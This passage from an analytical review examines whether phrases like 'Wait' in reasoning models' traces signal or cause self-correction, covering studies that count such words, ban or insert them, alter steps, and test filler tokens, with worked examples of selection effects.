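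At the start of each paragraph in a trace, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each possible first word. They averaged these probabilities over each trace, then separately over the right traces and the wrong ones.

| First word of a paragraph | R1-32B, right → wrong traces | s1.1-32B, right → wrong | QwQ-32B, right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.4% → 25.8% | 8.2% → 10.5% | not listed |
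| Alternatively | 3.7% → 9.0% | 10.3% → 18.4% | 7.8% → 17.8% |
| Therefore | 4.1% → 1.6% | 5.9% → 2.8% | 7.6% → 3.6% |

"Wait" opened roughly a quarter of the paragraphs in R1-32B's wrong traces, but only about 15 percent in its right ones. The pattern isn't universal, since the paper's list for QwQ-32B omits "Wait" even though it includes "This", whose probability differed by less than half a percentage point between the two groups.

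Hwang and colleagues suggest that models use such words to steer a faulty trace back towards the right answer. That may happen, but these figures can't show it, because the traces counted as wrong include only those that stayed wrong.

A simpler explanation is a selection effect, a difference between two groups that comes from which cases end up in each. The questions ranged from MATH-500 problems to the AIME and graduate-level science, and the harder ones presumably supplied most of the wrong traces. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90 percent of its attempts and a hard one in 10 percent, whether or not it writes "Wait". Suppose also that it writes the word in 1 percent of its attempts at the easy problem and 10 percent at the hard one.

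| Invented example | With "Wait" | Of these, right | Without "Wait" | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 10 | 9 | 990 | 891 |
| Hard problem | 100 | 10 | 900 | 90 |
| Both together | 110 | 19 (17%) | 1,890 | 981 (52%) |

The word makes no difference to either problem, yet traces that contain it are right only a third as often.

If the selection effect explains the table of real models, "Wait" should appear more often when a model is uncertain, and there is some evidence that it does. Hwang and colleagues took the probability of words typical of correct traces and subtracted the probability of words typical of wrong ones. The difference correlated with the models' stated confidence at 0.99 for R1-32B and 0.86 for QwQ-32B, though values that high probably come from averaging over a handful of confidence levels. When the researchers instead measured confidence for each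 trace from its token probabilities, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.72.

*Understanding Aha Moments* gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In puzzle solutions by a small model distilled from R1, sentences containing "Wait" or "Is that possible?" tended to have a lower average probability than sentences that restated the puzzle. The evidence is weaker because a sentence copied from the prompt is easy to predict no matter how doubtful the answer is.

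### Rethinking and rechecking

To see what follows a "Wait", Hwang and colleagues cut traces at successive points and computed the probability of the correct answer, one digit at a time:

$$P(a) = \prod_{t} P(d_t \mid d_1, \dots, d_{t-1}, \text{trace so far})$$

In the pencil problem, if the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a first digit of 1, then 0.8 to a second digit of 4 and 0.9 to a third digit of 6, the probability of 146 is about 0.65.

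In traces that reached the right answer, this probability usually rose sharply once, which they call the probability jump. They located it at the point with the largest difference between the average of the four measurements before it and the average of the four after it. If the probabilities are 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05 before a point and 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.94 after it, the averages are 0.03 and 0.91, so the jump is 0.88.

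They then classified every "Wait" before the jump as rethinking and every one after it as rechecking (the paper calls these "rethink" and "recall"). In the original pencil trace, the jump would presumably come around line 6, where the model corrects the product, so the "Wait" in line 5 would count as rethinking. Because the labels depend only on position, a "Wait, let me double-check" near the beginning would also count as rethinking, even if it changed nothing.

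The two models trained on R1's traces used "wait" differently. In its correct answers, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinking "waits" as R1-32B, but each was only about a quarter as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. The two models wrote similar numbers of rechecking "waits". Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to write "wait" from a thousand examples without learning when it is useful.

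The number of "waits" explains some of this difference. If each trace has a single jump, writing 1.5 times as many "waits" before it lowers the share that closely precede it to about two thirds of what it would otherwise be. That is still far from a quarter, so R1-32B's "waits" do seem to be better placed, or its jumps larger. I'd most want to see a comparison with paragraphs that open in some other way, which is missing here, because a jump might be just as likely to follow "So".

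They also blocked words during generation and averaged accuracy over the three question sets.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Words typical of right traces blocked | Words typical of wrong traces blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

In the two heavily trained models, blocking the words typical of wrong traces hurt performance more than blocking those typical of right ones, which suggests that the words typical of wrong traces are of some use. But the researchers blocked five words at a time, and QwQ-32B's list contains "The", "This" and "In" but not "Wait". For R1-32B, blocking both lists hurt performance less than blocking one, so differences of a point or so may be noise. Hwang and colleagues call their analyses correlational and say that testing the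 role of "Wait" would require interventions on individual occurrences.

### A million traces and a misleading average

In a larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested directly whether changing course makes a model more likely to answer correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with GRPO and collected more than a million traces during training. All three models worked on MATH-500 problems. The smallest also tried cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car from a crowded grid.

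The researchers detected shifts in two stages. A program first searched each trace for cues such as "wait", "hold on" and "actually", and counted any trace without a cue as having no shift. GPT-4o then judged whether the model had materially revised its plan, for instance by rejecting a candidate answer or switching methods. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test traces. The annotators' instructions excluded minor arithmetic fixes, but only some versions of GPT-4o's instructions excluded small edits, so it is unclear whether correcting 194 to 204 in the pencil trace would count as a shift.

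Shifts occurred in 6.31 percent of all traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57 percent of the time, compared with 16.44 percent for traces without one. Most of this gap comes from pooling three very different tasks.

| Task, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 83,200 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
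| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |

Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, made up about 83 percent of the traces with a shift but only 41 percent of the others. Even if shifts had made no difference on any of the three tasks, the traces with a shift would have averaged only about 5.2 percent accuracy. The mix of tasks therefore explains roughly four fifths of the gap.

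On mathematics, shifts went with lower accuracy in all three models. To account for difficulty, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran regressions that give each problem its own baseline, which in effect compares attempts at the same problem. The accuracy gap shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. On the crossword clues, the 10.5-point advantage fell to 3.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

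The paper describes shifts as "generally harmful to accuracy", but even the smaller gaps don't establish that, because the selection effect can also occur among attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem. In 60 it is right from the start and never reconsiders. In the other 40 it makes a mistake, and in 20 of those it shifts to a new approach, which leads to the right answer 8 times. Accuracy is then 40 percent with a shift and 75 percent without, even though the shifts raised the number of right answers from 60 to 68. The prompt's 750-token limit on mathematics may also have widened the gap, since a model that starts over is more likely to reach the limit.

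The same method gave a similar gap for DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy was 54 percent without a shift and 20 percent with one. These numbers are hard to trust because a much smaller model distilled from R1 solved 89.5 percent of the same problems in Kou and colleagues' study. The paper that reports the gap also gives R1's shift rate as no more than 0.25 percent in its text but about 5 percent in its tables.

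The crossword traces include an example of a cached template. The prompt included an instruction to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, and a worked example in which a first attempt at the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish" fails and a second gives INSOLE. That clue was also in the test set, and in one printed trace the model copied the example's recovery almost word for word. In another trace it used the same script on a different clue and solved it by "substituting" SCARE for SCARE, which changed nothing. Each clue has 640 traces, and only about 200 crossword traces with a shift were right, so a few such clues could explain the whole advantage.

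The paper presents both traces as examples of "aha moments" in a stricter sense. A case counts only if the model nearly always failed the problem and rarely shifted on it at earlier checkpoints, but now does better in traces with a shift than it does overall. Such cases made up at most 3.5 percent of problem-checkpoint pairs in any setting. Some are based on one correct answer in eight attempts. In one of them, the model calculated an angle of −40 degrees, wrote that an angle should be positive and answered 40, which happened to be correct.

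### Telling a model to reconsider

An inserted cue avoids some of these problems, because the researchers decide when it appears. After each answer, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried the model again, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second attempt changed 50,574 wrong answers to right ones and 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy hardly changed on the other two tasks. In smaller tests on mathematics, accuracy rose 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and fell 4.2 points for Llama.

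The paper doesn't report a second attempt without the cue. Chance alone can't explain the gain, since an independent new attempt would on average be no better than the first. But if the model could see its first solution, it had a draft to improve and a new token budget, and either might have helped even without "Wait". The researchers tried three other wordings, but all of them told the model that its reasoning might be wrong, so these tests don't show whether a neutral request would have worked as well.

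The gain was 15.4 points for the fifth of the mathematics answers where the model was least certain and 5.8 points for the rest. The researchers take this to mean that reconsidering helps most when the model is uncertain. Part of the difference is probably regression to the mean, because selecting unusually uncertain attempts also selects unusually bad ones, and a new attempt would tend to be better anyway. In a regression that controlled for the problem and the first result, uncertainty no longer clearly predicted success on the second attempt.

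### How often reflection changes an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often eight reasoning models changed their answers on five sets of mathematics problems. The models ranged in size from 7 billion parameters to a later version of R1. The researchers used another language model to mark each line of a trace that gave a possible final answer, and they counted the text between two such lines as a reflection. The original pencil trace gives 136, then 146, then 146 again, so it would contain one correction and one confirmation.

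Reflections in real traces rarely correct a wrong answer. More than 90 percent left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, although the text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens.

As with early answering, the accuracy lost without reflection measures its value better than the share of answers it changes. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 30 percent fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Its error rate therefore rose by about a quarter, from 15.3 to 19.1 percent. The count of corrections also excludes mistakes that a model fixes before it first states an answer, and Hwang and colleagues' rethinking "waits" would mostly occur before that point.

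Two of the training experiments bear on the claim about R1-Zero. The first compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Training made first answers 7.7 points more accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points more accurate in the 32-billion-parameter one. Self-correction barely improved, with the benefit from reflection growing by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. However, both models had already been trained on long traces, so the experiment doesn't replicate R1-Zero's training, which started from a base model.

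In the other experiment, they fine-tuned two small models on traces for the same problems and varied the share of traces that contained a successful correction from none to all. Training on more corrections did not make the models better at correcting, and the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between about 4 and 6 percent.

Kang and colleagues also found more reflections on easier problem sets. This can still fit with the idea that difficulty produces reconsideration. A model reaches an answer early on an easy problem and then rechecks it several times, perhaps out of habit. On a hard problem, it spends more of the trace getting to a first answer and can hesitate along the way.

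### Noticing a problem and fixing it

A phrase can therefore track uncertainty without helping to correct errors. Someone who is unsure of a sum may say "wait", add it up again and get the same wrong total. Consistent with this, Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations are about half as common in traces where a probe is confident throughout. On mathematics, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found fewer shifts in the more uncertain traces, which fits less well. But they counted changes of plan rather than words such as "wait", and they averaged uncertainty over the whole trace, so a trace in which the model struggled without changing its plan would count as uncertain and have no shifts.

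The difference between noticing an error and fixing it is easiest to see on problems where first answers are often wrong. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3, on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures, letter shapes and positions. In traces that showed both a first and a final answer, the models corrected 3.1 to 22.8 percent of their wrong first answers and changed 0 to 11.1 percent of their right ones to wrong ones. For all eleven, final answers were more accurate than first answers, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Some of the visible traces were very short (about 100 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol) and may leave out most of the reasoning.

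The models often wrote that a clue conflicted with their current answer, but in 33 to 67 percent of the traces where they did so, depending on the model, they made no effective revision. To test whether the earlier reasoning kept the models from revising, Guo and colleagues took 60 points at which Qwen 3.7 Plus had noted a conflict while favouring a wrong answer. When the model continued from its own reasoning, it kept the wrong answer 57 percent of the time. When they removed that reasoning and left only the puzzle and a note of the evidence and the conflict, it kept the answer 25 percent of the time. But it mostly switched to another wrong answer, and reached the right one in only 18 percent of cases, up from 10 percent.

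They also tested how well the wording alone identifies real revisions, using 110 traces in which people had confirmed 62 effective revisions. Reflective phrases scored 65.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Criteria that also tracked the answer, the evidence and the fit between them scored 80.3. The phrases are a fair clue to where a revision might be. The higher-scoring criteria depend partly on knowing the puzzle's solution, which a reader checking a trace's answer does not have.

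## What happens when phrases or steps are removed, altered or inserted?

When a model writes "Wait" and then corrects a mistake, the transcript can't show whether the word triggered the correction or merely came before it. To find out, researchers have to change the text and see what the model does next. They ban certain words, insert them where the model would have stopped, or alter whole steps.

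Reasoning models can often do without "Wait", partly because they still check their work using other words. Inserting "Wait" can still prompt a useful check, but the gains are small and soon run out. Many of the steps that barely affect the answer are calculations, so text that has little effect isn't always stock phrasing.

### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, used a method called NOWAIT to stop models from writing such words. They listed 17 frequent words from QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check", "verify" and "now". For each model, they found every token that contained a listed word and removed accidental matches by hand ("Ohio" contains "oh"). They then gave the remaining tokens such low scores that the model almost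 never chose them.

| Model | AMC 2023 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Cut in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Qwen3-32B's traces shrank much less than the "up to 27%–51%" reported in the abstract. The largest cuts, of 40 to 60 percent, were in traces from Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images.

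Most of the changes in accuracy are too small to interpret. Each AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran it five times, so a two-point change is three attempts out of 150. They also counted any trace longer than 32,768 tokens as wrong, so the ban could have raised accuracy just by helping traces finish in time. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives some support for this. Penalising eight similar words lowered accuracy only slightly and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens, while failures from excessive reflection and cut-off responses fell from 86 to 37 percent.

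Accuracy fell more on EMMA-mini, a set of visual reasoning problems, where Kimi-VL dropped from 34.8 to 27.5 percent and QvQ-72B-Preview from 32 to 28 percent. It also fell more for the smaller Qwen3 models, which Alibaba made by distillation. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues infer that distilled models depend on these words because they learned to reason by copying traces full of them. However, these models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the Qwen3 model that performed well without the words, so size could also be the reason. In Hwang and colleagues' suppression test, a distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost less than four points.

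In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that suppressing words such as "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore" lowered accuracy substantially, while suppressing the same number of other tokens at random made little difference. They identified these words by estimating how much information the activations at each token shared with those for the correct answer. In QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1, the estimate spiked at no more than 5 percent of positions. When the researchers translated the activations at these spikes into words, they mostly got these four.

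The two results may be compatible. "So" and "Therefore" introduce conclusions, and NOWAIT doesn't ban them. Most of Qian and colleagues' models are also distilled, and NOWAIT hurt performance most on mathematics in distilled models. The comparison with random tokens is fair only if the model uses those tokens about as often, since banning words it rarely writes can't do much harm.

NOWAIT also doesn't stop a model from checking its work. Wang and colleagues compare two of Qwen3-32B's solutions to the same AMC problem. With NOWAIT, the model still discarded a false root and substituted its result into both original equations. Without it, the model kept writing phrases like "let me check again" and worked through essentially the same algebra five times. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can reflect without the banned words, so banning them is a poor test of whether reflection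 matters.

*Reflection Steering* (2026) changes the activations associated with reflection and leaves the model's vocabulary alone. This cut thinking tokens on GPQA-Diamond by 21 percent and kept accuracy on MATH-500 within one point. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) keeps reflection words and uses each one as a cue to test whether the model already has enough to answer. The paper warns that banning these words entirely can disrupt reasoning, though it is also promoting its own alternative.

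### Adding "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from a Gemini model to make s1-32B. Whenever this model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the end-of-thinking marker and appended "Wait". They call this budget forcing, a term that also covers cutting long traces at a limit. In one printed example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the inserted word, it went through the letters again and found three.

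With enough insertions, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50 to 57 percent, or two more problems out of 30. Accuracy stopped rising at about six insertions, and too many could send the model into loops. When the researchers compared different words, they blocked the ending twice for each word.

| What followed the blocked ending | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ending not blocked) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
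| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The second row is the control, in which the model was made to continue without being given a word. It solved 14 fewer problems on MATH-500 and answered five fewer questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond than when it was not made to continue. With "Hmm" or "Wait" added, it matched its original score on MATH-500 and exceeded it on GPQA-Diamond. The words therefore seem to have an effect that extra length alone does not. The choice of word hardly matters, since "Wait" beat "Hmm" by a single AIME problem.

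Later tests were less encouraging. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in s1 to the other half of budget forcing, in which the researchers cut traces off and so lowered accuracy at the short end of the curve. Wu also appended "Wait" to finished responses from four other models on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept its answer 99 percent of the time after the first "Wait" and 98 percent after the second, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8 percent. After the second "Wait", it repeated its previous response word for word in more than half the cases. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed its answer more often and improved from 15.6 to 18.9 percent. Some answers went back and forth between right and wrong, so a user who didn't know the solution would not know when to stop adding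 "Wait".

*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. After reinforcement learning with a fixed length limit, the model no longer gained from a larger token budget. Appending "Wait" made it generate more tokens but did not restore the gains.

Inserting a "wait" can also lead a model to produce more of them. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, inserting one made further ones about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. Repeated "waits" may therefore result from an earlier "wait" rather than a new reason for doubt.

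Removing "Wait" does little harm and adding it sometimes helps, but the two methods act at different points and mostly on different models. Budget forcing adds a few cues at the end, where s1-32B might otherwise stop without a check. NOWAIT removes cues throughout the traces of models that already check their work many times. If a first check corrects a few answers and a fifth corrects almost none, one model can gain from an extra check while another loses little by skipping several. Other wording can lead to the same check, so "Wait" may be enough to start one without being necessary.

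### Planting a mistake

If "Wait" reports that something has gone wrong, it should appear more often after a mistake. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving a model the opening of a correct solution, and separately a copy with one arithmetic error. They recorded how often "wait", "hmm", "actually" or a similar word appeared within two sentences. Let $H$ be this rate after an error and $F$ the rate without one. From signal detection theory they took two measures,

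$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A high $d'$ means that the words separate faulty openings from correct ones well, and a low $c$ means that the model writes them readily in either case.

For example, if $H$ is 60 percent and $F$ is 20 percent, then $d'$ is about 1.10 and $c$ about 0.29. If training raises the rates to 90 and 40 percent, $d'$ rises to 1.53 and $c$ falls to −0.51. Kou and colleagues found a change in this direction in OLMo-3 during reinforcement learning applied directly to its base model. The words became a more sensitive signal, but the model also produced them more readily.

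After training, "Wait" can follow more of a model's mistakes and yet be weaker evidence of one. In the invented example, the words at first appeared 60 percent of the time after a mistake and 20 percent of the time without one, which made them three times as likely after a mistake. After training, those figures rose to 90 and 40 percent, so the words were only 2.25 times as likely after a mistake.

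### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered individual steps to measure how much each one affects the answer. Their score accounts for both whether the model needs the step when the earlier text is intact and whether the step can support the answer when the earlier text is unreliable.

They treat each sentence as a step and alter it by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. After the step, they append "The final result is" and read off the probability of $y^*$, the answer that the model gave after its full trace. Let $q$ be the question, $C$ the earlier steps and $s$ the step in question, with $C'$ and $s'$ as their altered versions. The necessity term is

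$$N = P(y^* \mid q, C, s) - P(y^* \mid q, C, s')$$

and the sufficiency term makes the same comparison after altered earlier steps:

$$S = P(y^* \mid q, C', s) - P(y^* \mid q, C', s')$$

The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two,

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(|N| + |S|)$$

It ignores their signs because a step that leads the model astray has affected it too.

Suppose altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.982 to 0.980 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.304 to 0.300 when it is not. The differences, 0.002 and 0.004, average to a score of 0.003. Zhao and colleagues count steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. If altering another step lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.42 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.75 to 0.15 when it is not, the differences are 0.55 and 0.60, and the score is 0.575.

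The sufficiency term partly answers the objection that a check will look useless when it confirms a correct answer. In the version of the pencil trace where line 3 already gives 204 and line 6 repeats the multiplication, altering line 6 has little effect while lines 3 and 4 are correct, so $N$ is close to zero. If the researchers also change line 3 to 206 and line 4 to 149, a model that uses the check should give 146 a higher probability when line 6 gives 204 than when it gives 203. The check would then get a higher score, even though it changed nothing in the original trace.

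This is only a partial answer, because the test shows whether a model uses a check that is already on the page. It doesn't show whether the model would have written one after making a mistake. Forcing an answer can also make an essential step score low. Just after line 6, the model still has to subtract 58 without writing anything. If it can't, 146 will be unlikely with or without the correct product, and line 6 will score low. This may be one reason why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average.

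### How many steps are decorative?

On MATH problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though not consistently. In AIME solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3.

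Zhao and colleagues sorted the low-scoring steps by type and found that calculations were the largest group. The rest included checks, restatements, definitions of variables and alternative approaches. A calculation can therefore contribute as little as a phrase like "Let me think". But calculations may be the largest group only because they make up most of a mathematical trace, so this result doesn't show that they are more likely than other steps to score low.

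One low-scoring check did start with a stock phrase. A model had worked out that the side of an octagon was about 4.142 inches, which rounds to 4.14. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute", repeated the calculation with more decimal places, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

To test whether low-scoring steps were needed, the researchers removed them from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. This comparison probably makes the score look more informative than it is, because a step that states the answer should score high and so remain when low-scoring steps are removed.

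They also fine-tuned the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces, with half the steps removed. On held-out MATH problems, its accuracy stayed at 88 percent while the average trace shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The abstract reports a 66 percent cut, which is closer to the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K, the traces became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76 to 87 percent. A model can evidently learn to leave out much of this text, although this one may also have learned to solve the problems a little differently.

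### Making a model use a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a difference in the activations between steps that a model uses and steps that it ignores. They averaged the activations over steps with scores of at least 0.9, did the same for steps with scores of zero, and took the difference as a direction for steering. They tested it on steps with altered numbers, in two situations:

- The model had ignored the altered step and answered correctly. Adding the direction should make it follow the step and go wrong.
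- The altered step had misled the model. Subtracting the direction should make it ignore the step and recover.

The table shows how often steering changed the answer on MATH problems as intended, with a random direction of the same strength for comparison.

| Model | Made to follow the step (random) | Made to ignore the step (random) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8% (2.0%) | 69.2% (30.2%) |
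| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% (5.0%) | 54.2% (47.9%) |
| Nemotron | 59.5% (21.5%) | 56.3% (44.6%) |

The paper's claim that steering models to ignore a step works far better than random directions holds only for the Qwen model. In the other two, random directions worked almost as well. The figures also come from whichever layer worked best. The evidence for steering models to follow a step is more convincing, because random directions rarely had that effect outside the Nemotron model.

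The researchers then examined cases in which their changes to earlier numbers had led a model to ignore a correct self-check and give a wrong answer. Steering the activations at the check restored the right answer in up to about 51 percent of these cases. The model could therefore use the content of the check, but by default it had relied on the faulty text before it.

### Phrases that contain no numbers

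A score based on changing numbers can't be applied directly to a step like "Wait, let me double-check that", which has no numbers. Zhao and colleagues delete such a step instead of altering it, and change only the numbers in the earlier steps, according to the paper's appendix.

Deleting a phrase still doesn't reveal its effect on later text if the model must answer immediately. In the original pencil trace, the model has written 136 by line 5. If it must answer right after "Wait, let me double-check that", it will presumably say 136, just as it would without the sentence. The phrase therefore scores close to zero, even if it leads the model to redo the multiplication and find 146. A score near zero can show that a model ignores a calculation, but not that a trigger is filler, because a trigger affects the answer through the text that follows it.

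Zhao and colleagues extended the score to commonsense questions by having GPT-5 distort each step, for example by replacing "bookstores" with "train stations". This method can alter claims that contain no numbers, but a bare "Hmm" contains no claim to distort, and the forced answer would still come too soon.

### Letting the model continue

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by letting the model write the rest of its solution. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten MATH problems that it solved in 25 to 75 percent of its attempts. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it.

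Restarting the model from before a sentence often produces the same sentence in slightly different words, and this tells the researchers little about what would happen without it. They therefore kept only the restarts whose next sentence differed in meaning. If $A$ is the final answer with sentence $S$ in place, and $A'$ the answer when the model writes a different sentence $T$ instead, the importance of $S$ is

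$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions of answers differ. The advantage score that Du and colleagues use has no such filter.

By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty (including backtracking) mattered most, and calculations mattered less. When the researchers instead forced an answer after each sentence, calculations ranked highest. Forcing an answer attributes the importance to the sentence that states a number, even if an earlier sentence had already made that calculation almost certain.

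One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, for a total of 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of eventually giving the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. It then calculated that the number was 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, and rechecked both conversions before explaining the mistake. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

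They also hid one sentence at a time from the model's later computation and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. In the same trace, hiding the decision to recheck the answer of 20 had a marked effect on the later sentence identifying the conflict. Across the 20 traces, however, the results correlated only weakly with those from the restarts, at 0.20 on average. Hiding text also creates a situation that never occurred in the model's training.

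These results are the best evidence here that a sentence of doubt can change how a solution proceeds, but they come from cases where it had a good chance of doing so. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model found difficult and left out every sentence after the point where more than 98 percent of restarts gave the same answer, which would have excluded most routine double-checks of a settled answer. They also categorized whole sentences, such as a decision to convert a number, so the results don't show how much the word "Wait" contributes by itself.

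### When the words describe no computation

A phrase might also help just by adding tokens, although the dots that Lanham and colleagues tried brought no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to benefit from dots. They trained a small model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The model learned to solve the task perfectly with dots before the answer, but failed on longer lists without them.

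The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included examples with the sum of every pair written out. These sums don't depend on one another, so the model can compute them in parallel at different dots. It didn't learn to use the dots from examples in which each step relied on an earlier result. Dots can't replace a long sequence of dependent steps, because a dot looks the same whatever the model has computed and so can't pass a result to the next step as a written number can.

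More recent models can use filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 short systems of equations to solve without written reasoning. Adding dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model whose normal reasoning the researchers suppressed, improved from 31 to 46 percent. The gain was much smaller when DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them (21 to 24 percent). Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones.

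Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results from the activations at the dots. To test whether the model used these results, they replaced the stored activations at DeepSeek V3's dots with those from a matched problem. This changed the answer in 35 percent of cases, but produced the other problem's answer in only 6 percent. The activations affect the answer, but swapping them more often disrupts the calculation than carries over the other problem's result.

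A sentence like "Hmm, let me make sure" could in principle give a model room for extra computation, as filler tokens do. But in these experiments the model had no other text to work with besides the filler. A long trace already contains thousands of tokens, so half a dozen more would probably add little. Levy and colleagues use the term "reasoning text" only for the tokens as a reader understands them in English. The dots helped the model compute even though they contained no reasoning text in this sense.

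Written steps can also help when they look meaningful but describe the wrong problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. One group learned from correct records of a standard search algorithm. A second group learned from the same records shuffled between mazes, so each maze had its own correct path but another maze's search. A third group saw only the paths.

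| Accuracy on new mazes | Path only | Correct search records | Shuffled search records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Cave-like type, not in training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

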